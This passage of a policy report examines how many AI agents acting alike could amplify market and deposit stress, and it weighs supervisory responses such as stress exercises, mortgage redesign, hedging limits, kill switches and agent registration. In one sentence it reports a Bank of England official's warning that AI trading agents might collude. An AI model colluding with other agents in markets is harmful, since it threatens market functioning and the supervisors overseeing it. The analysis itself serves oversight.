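Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England would test whether AI agents' "herding" could amplify sell-offs, Bruce reported in April. The committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, which the Bank denied. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank might go further and run a stress test.

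Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in May 2024 that trading algorithms based on neural networks could make markets highly correlated (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). He repeated the concern about AI trading agents this November, adding that they might collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). That month, the Bank said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions. The committee accepts the central point of the lockstep argument, since it thinks agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one does what it should (Business Quarter). It also thinks their use in the most important financial functions is still limited.

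Breeden points to a method that the Bank has already used with financial firms, which is to run a stress exercise in several rounds so that firms can respond to one another. A mortgage version could measure the loop gain before a real shock:

1. Developers run their agents with the mortgage rate half a point lower and report how many would apply.
2. Mortgage investors use these figures to report what they would buy, and the supervisor estimates that the purchases would lower rates by another 0.1 points.
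3. Everyone repeats the exercise with the lower rate, and the next round of purchases lowers rates by 0.02 points.

Each round adds a fifth as much as the one before, so the loop gain is 0.2 and the total fall is about 0.63 points. The result would depend on honest answers and on the price effect, which is hard to estimate. Brunnermeier warns that simulations with AI agents may also give different results if the model, the prompt or the policy being tested changes. He recommends using them to explore scenarios, and proposes a separate stress test in which a widely used model fails or is suddenly withdrawn.

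International guidance has concentrated on individual firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, consulted in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter describes 12 practices covering areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These could prevent a bad model from reaching customers, but they are less suited to lockstep, because every firm might pass its own tests and the problem would appear only when their agents acted together.

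### Changing the mortgage

A more direct approach is to change the contract that makes refinancing attractive. One proposal is a mortgage whose rate falls automatically whenever market rates do. Households would not need an agent to refinance for them, and lenders would not face a rush of applications. In the opening example, the ten million households would save $80 billion in refinancing fees, or $8,000 each.

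But investors would still need to hedge if rate cuts were automatic. Just after a cut, the loan pays about the market rate. If rates fall again, the loan's interest falls too and the investor gains almost nothing, but if rates rise, the borrower keeps the lower rate and the investor loses. The loan's duration is close to zero after a fall and grows quickly when rates rebound, so investors who hedge would have to sell bonds during the rebound. The contract would replace many fast agents with a single rule that applied to every borrower on the same day.

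Borrowers would also start with a rate about 1.1 percentage points higher, by Berger and colleagues' estimate, which adds about $4,400 a year on a $400,000 loan. Borrowers who are slowest to refinance would still gain over the life of the loan, while those who now refinance quickly would lose their subsidy.

A mortgage whose rate rose and fell with market rates would weaken the loop much more, because its value would change little. The household would bear the risk instead. If the rate on a new 30-year loan of $400,000 rose from 7.4 to 8.4 per cent, the monthly payment would rise by about $280, perhaps when the household could least afford it.

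Charges for early repayment would keep the fixed rate but make refinancing less attractive. Suppose a borrower with a $400,000 loan has to pay 2 per cent of the balance on top of $6,000 in fees. Under the threshold rule of Agarwal and colleagues, the borrower should then wait for rates to fall by about 1.8 percentage points instead of 1.1. Fewer falls in rates would start a wave of refinancing. But if every loan had the same charge, borrowers would still reach their thresholds together when rates fell far enough.

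A charge that fully compensated the investor would stop households from refinancing for a lower rate. If rates fell from 7.4 to 6.4 per cent at the start of a 30-year, $400,000 loan, the remaining payments would be worth about $443,000 to the investor. The charge would have to be about $43,000, and the household would gain nothing by refinancing. A mortgage's duration would then respond to rates much as an ordinary bond's does, and investors would rarely need to adjust their hedges.

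Borrowers would bear the cost, because they would lose the chance to benefit when rates fall. A family that had to sell its house after a divorce or a job change would also have to pay the charge for early repayment, unless the contract made an exception. In return, lenders could offer lower starting rates, because investors would no longer need compensation for early repayment. American regulators restricted these charges on home loans after the 2008 financial crisis to protect borrowers, so a large charge would mean reversing that policy.

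### Changing who hedges, and how often

Policymakers could leave mortgages as they are and encourage investors who don't hedge to own more of the bonds. In the earlier illustration for 2003, hedging a fifth of the change in duration produced a loop gain of about 0.16, which turned a shock of 50 basis points into a total move of about 60. If half of the hedgers' bonds went to investors who did not hedge, the loop gain would fall to 0.08 and the total move to about 54 basis points.

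The new owners would have to accept the risk. If the Federal Reserve bought $1 trillion of mortgage bonds with a duration of four, a one-point rise in rates would lower their value by about $40 billion. Taxpayers could bear part of that loss through smaller payments from the Federal Reserve to the government. Pension savers or mutual fund investors would bear the loss directly if they owned the bonds. The Federal Reserve also buys and sells bonds for other purposes, such as controlling inflation, so it could not easily promise to hold them to support the mortgage market.

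Letting hedgers trade less often may be cheaper. The fund described earlier had a target exposure of $2 million per percentage point, which fell to $1 million or rose to $3 million when rates moved by half a point. If its rules allowed any exposure from $1 million to $3 million, it would not have to trade after either move. Its investors would accept somewhat more risk, and it might need more capital to cover losses.

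Wide limits can create a new shared trigger if every fund reaches its limit at the same time. Supervisors could reduce that danger by letting funds have different limits, much as varied settings reduced selling in Kohli's share market. For fast-traded shares, this approach has better support than changing who owns them, but that support comes from a simulation, and no comparable test exists for mortgage hedgers.

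### Who has authority over a household's agent

Financial supervisors mostly oversee banks, brokers and funds, but a household's agent usually comes from a technology company that may never hold the household's money or lend to it. Consumer protection law can cover such a company if its agent misleads or harms the owner. In the lockstep argument, though, the agent serves its owner well, so the owner has no grounds for a complaint.

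American law on brokered deposits might not cover an AI agent that chooses where to deposit its users' money. Deposits that brokers place for customers tend to leave quickly when another bank pays more, so the law restricts banks with too little capital from accepting them. But it regulates the banks rather than the brokers, and it exempts an agent whose primary purpose is not to place deposits. That exemption may cover a general assistant that also books holidays and writes emails. Even without it, the bank might not know that software had chosen where to put the money.

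Britain can supervise some technology companies through its regime for critical third parties, which covers key suppliers to the financial system. In April, Bruce reported that Parliament's Treasury Committee had criticised the government for not using these powers. The government expected to choose the first companies by the end of 2026. The regime is a natural way to oversee a model that many banks depend on, but a household's agent may use no technology supplied to banks and so fall outside it.

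One modest reform would require agents to identify themselves. The Bank of England's committee thinks financial firms will need to know which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it had permission to do. Supervisors could then count transactions by agents and see how fast the number was growing. But banks that wanted to keep cheap deposits could use the same identification to block agents, so the rule might need to limit when banks could block them.

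Legislators could also give supervisors direct authority over agents that move deposits or apply for loans. Supervisors might then require developers to report their agents' thresholds, or limit how fast agents could withdraw money from one bank. Such a limit would slow savers' access to their money, and some might withdraw early to avoid it. The rules would also need to cover small developers and agents that people run on their own computers. Chile took a decade to control one firm that gave mass advice by email, partly because existing rules did not cover it.

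Brunnermeier proposes that nobody should release an AI model or AI-based financial product until supervisors have a more capable model. This would help supervisors examine agents whose strategies they could not otherwise understand. It would also require the leading AI companies to give their best systems to supervisors first, and would delay useful products. The requirement is hard to justify for a refinancing agent that follows a simple threshold rule, because the supervisor can already understand the agent's decision and the difficulty is knowing how many other agents will make the same one.

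### The case for existing rules

Existing rules that apply to both people and software may be enough, because the damage from lockstep passes through firms that supervisors already regulate. A bank needs enough cash to survive a rush of withdrawals, whoever starts it, and a leveraged fund needs enough spare assets to survive a jump in yields, whether pension trustees or AI agents cause it. Rules written for AI agents could also miss lockstep set off by a newsletter or a simple program.

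In the earlier example, a day of withdrawals by agents left a bank $5 billion short of cash. A supervisor could require the bank to hold an extra $5 billion in cash without learning anything about the agents. If the bank earned two percentage points less on cash than on loans, this would cost it $100 million a year. The bank would probably pass some of that cost on to savers and borrowers through lower deposit rates or higher loan rates.

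Brunnermeier's pessimism about understanding AI gives some support to this approach. He recommends that central banks facing agents that can outsmart them use strict, simple rules that do not depend on predicting the agents. He admits that such rules penalise good and bad risks alike. A larger cash requirement has the same drawback, since it applies even to a bank whose savers would never have left.

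Breeden is less sure that existing frameworks will remain sufficient, because they were written without autonomous agents in mind. For example, supervisors normally base the cash requirement on how quickly savers withdrew their money in the past, and most of those savers did not have agents. Supervisors need new information to set the requirement sensibly, even if the rule can stay the same.

Regulators already have powers over many of the investors whose mortgage hedging could destabilise the market, so new authority over agents would mainly provide better information. The gap in existing powers is more serious for deposits, because agents themselves could move money out of a bank within minutes. In both cases, reporting rules for large developers would cost far less than trying to approve or slow every agent, and would help supervisors decide whether stronger measures are needed.

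| Measure | Link in the chain | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Trading after a large price move | Has helped to contain flash crashes; weak fit with mortgages | Traders may rush to act before the halt |
| Kill switch for AI agents | Agents' ability to trade | No real test | Removes hedges and willing buyers |
| Separate venues | Spread of trouble from fast to slow trading | Brunnermeier's argument; no test with AI agents | Less efficient trading in normal times |
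| Human approval | Step from decision to action | Can catch mistakes; would not stop a wave of good decisions | Delay and careless approvals |
| Pooled reports of agents' trades or thresholds | Detection of bunching | Kohli's simulation for trades; none for mortgage thresholds | Reporting effort; traders may exploit published figures |
| Register of shared models and data | Spread of a single fault | Simulated faults did more damage at larger providers | Frequent updates and disclosure of sensitive information |
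| Stress exercises in several rounds | Detection of feedback before a shock | Used with financial firms; no results yet from Project Logos | Staff time and false confidence in the results |
| Automatic cuts in mortgage rates | Need for households to apply | Models of household costs; hedging would remain | Higher starting rates |
| Charges for early repayment | Households' incentive to refinance | Follows from the refinancing threshold | Borrowers lose savings and may be unable to afford to move |
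| Bond owners who do not hedge | Share of duration changes that investors hedge | Weaker link between duration and bond returns when the Federal Reserve held more | Taxpayers or savers bear the interest-rate risk |
| Wider, varied limits for hedgers | Amount of trading after each move in rates | Varied settings worked in simulated share markets | More risk for funds and their investors |
| Larger cash reserves at banks | Ability to survive fast withdrawals | Follows from the bank's cash needs | Lower deposit rates or dearer loans |
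| Direct authority over consumer agents | Speed and timing of agents' actions | Chile's curbs on mass advice preceded a steep fall in switching | Slower service and difficult enforcement |
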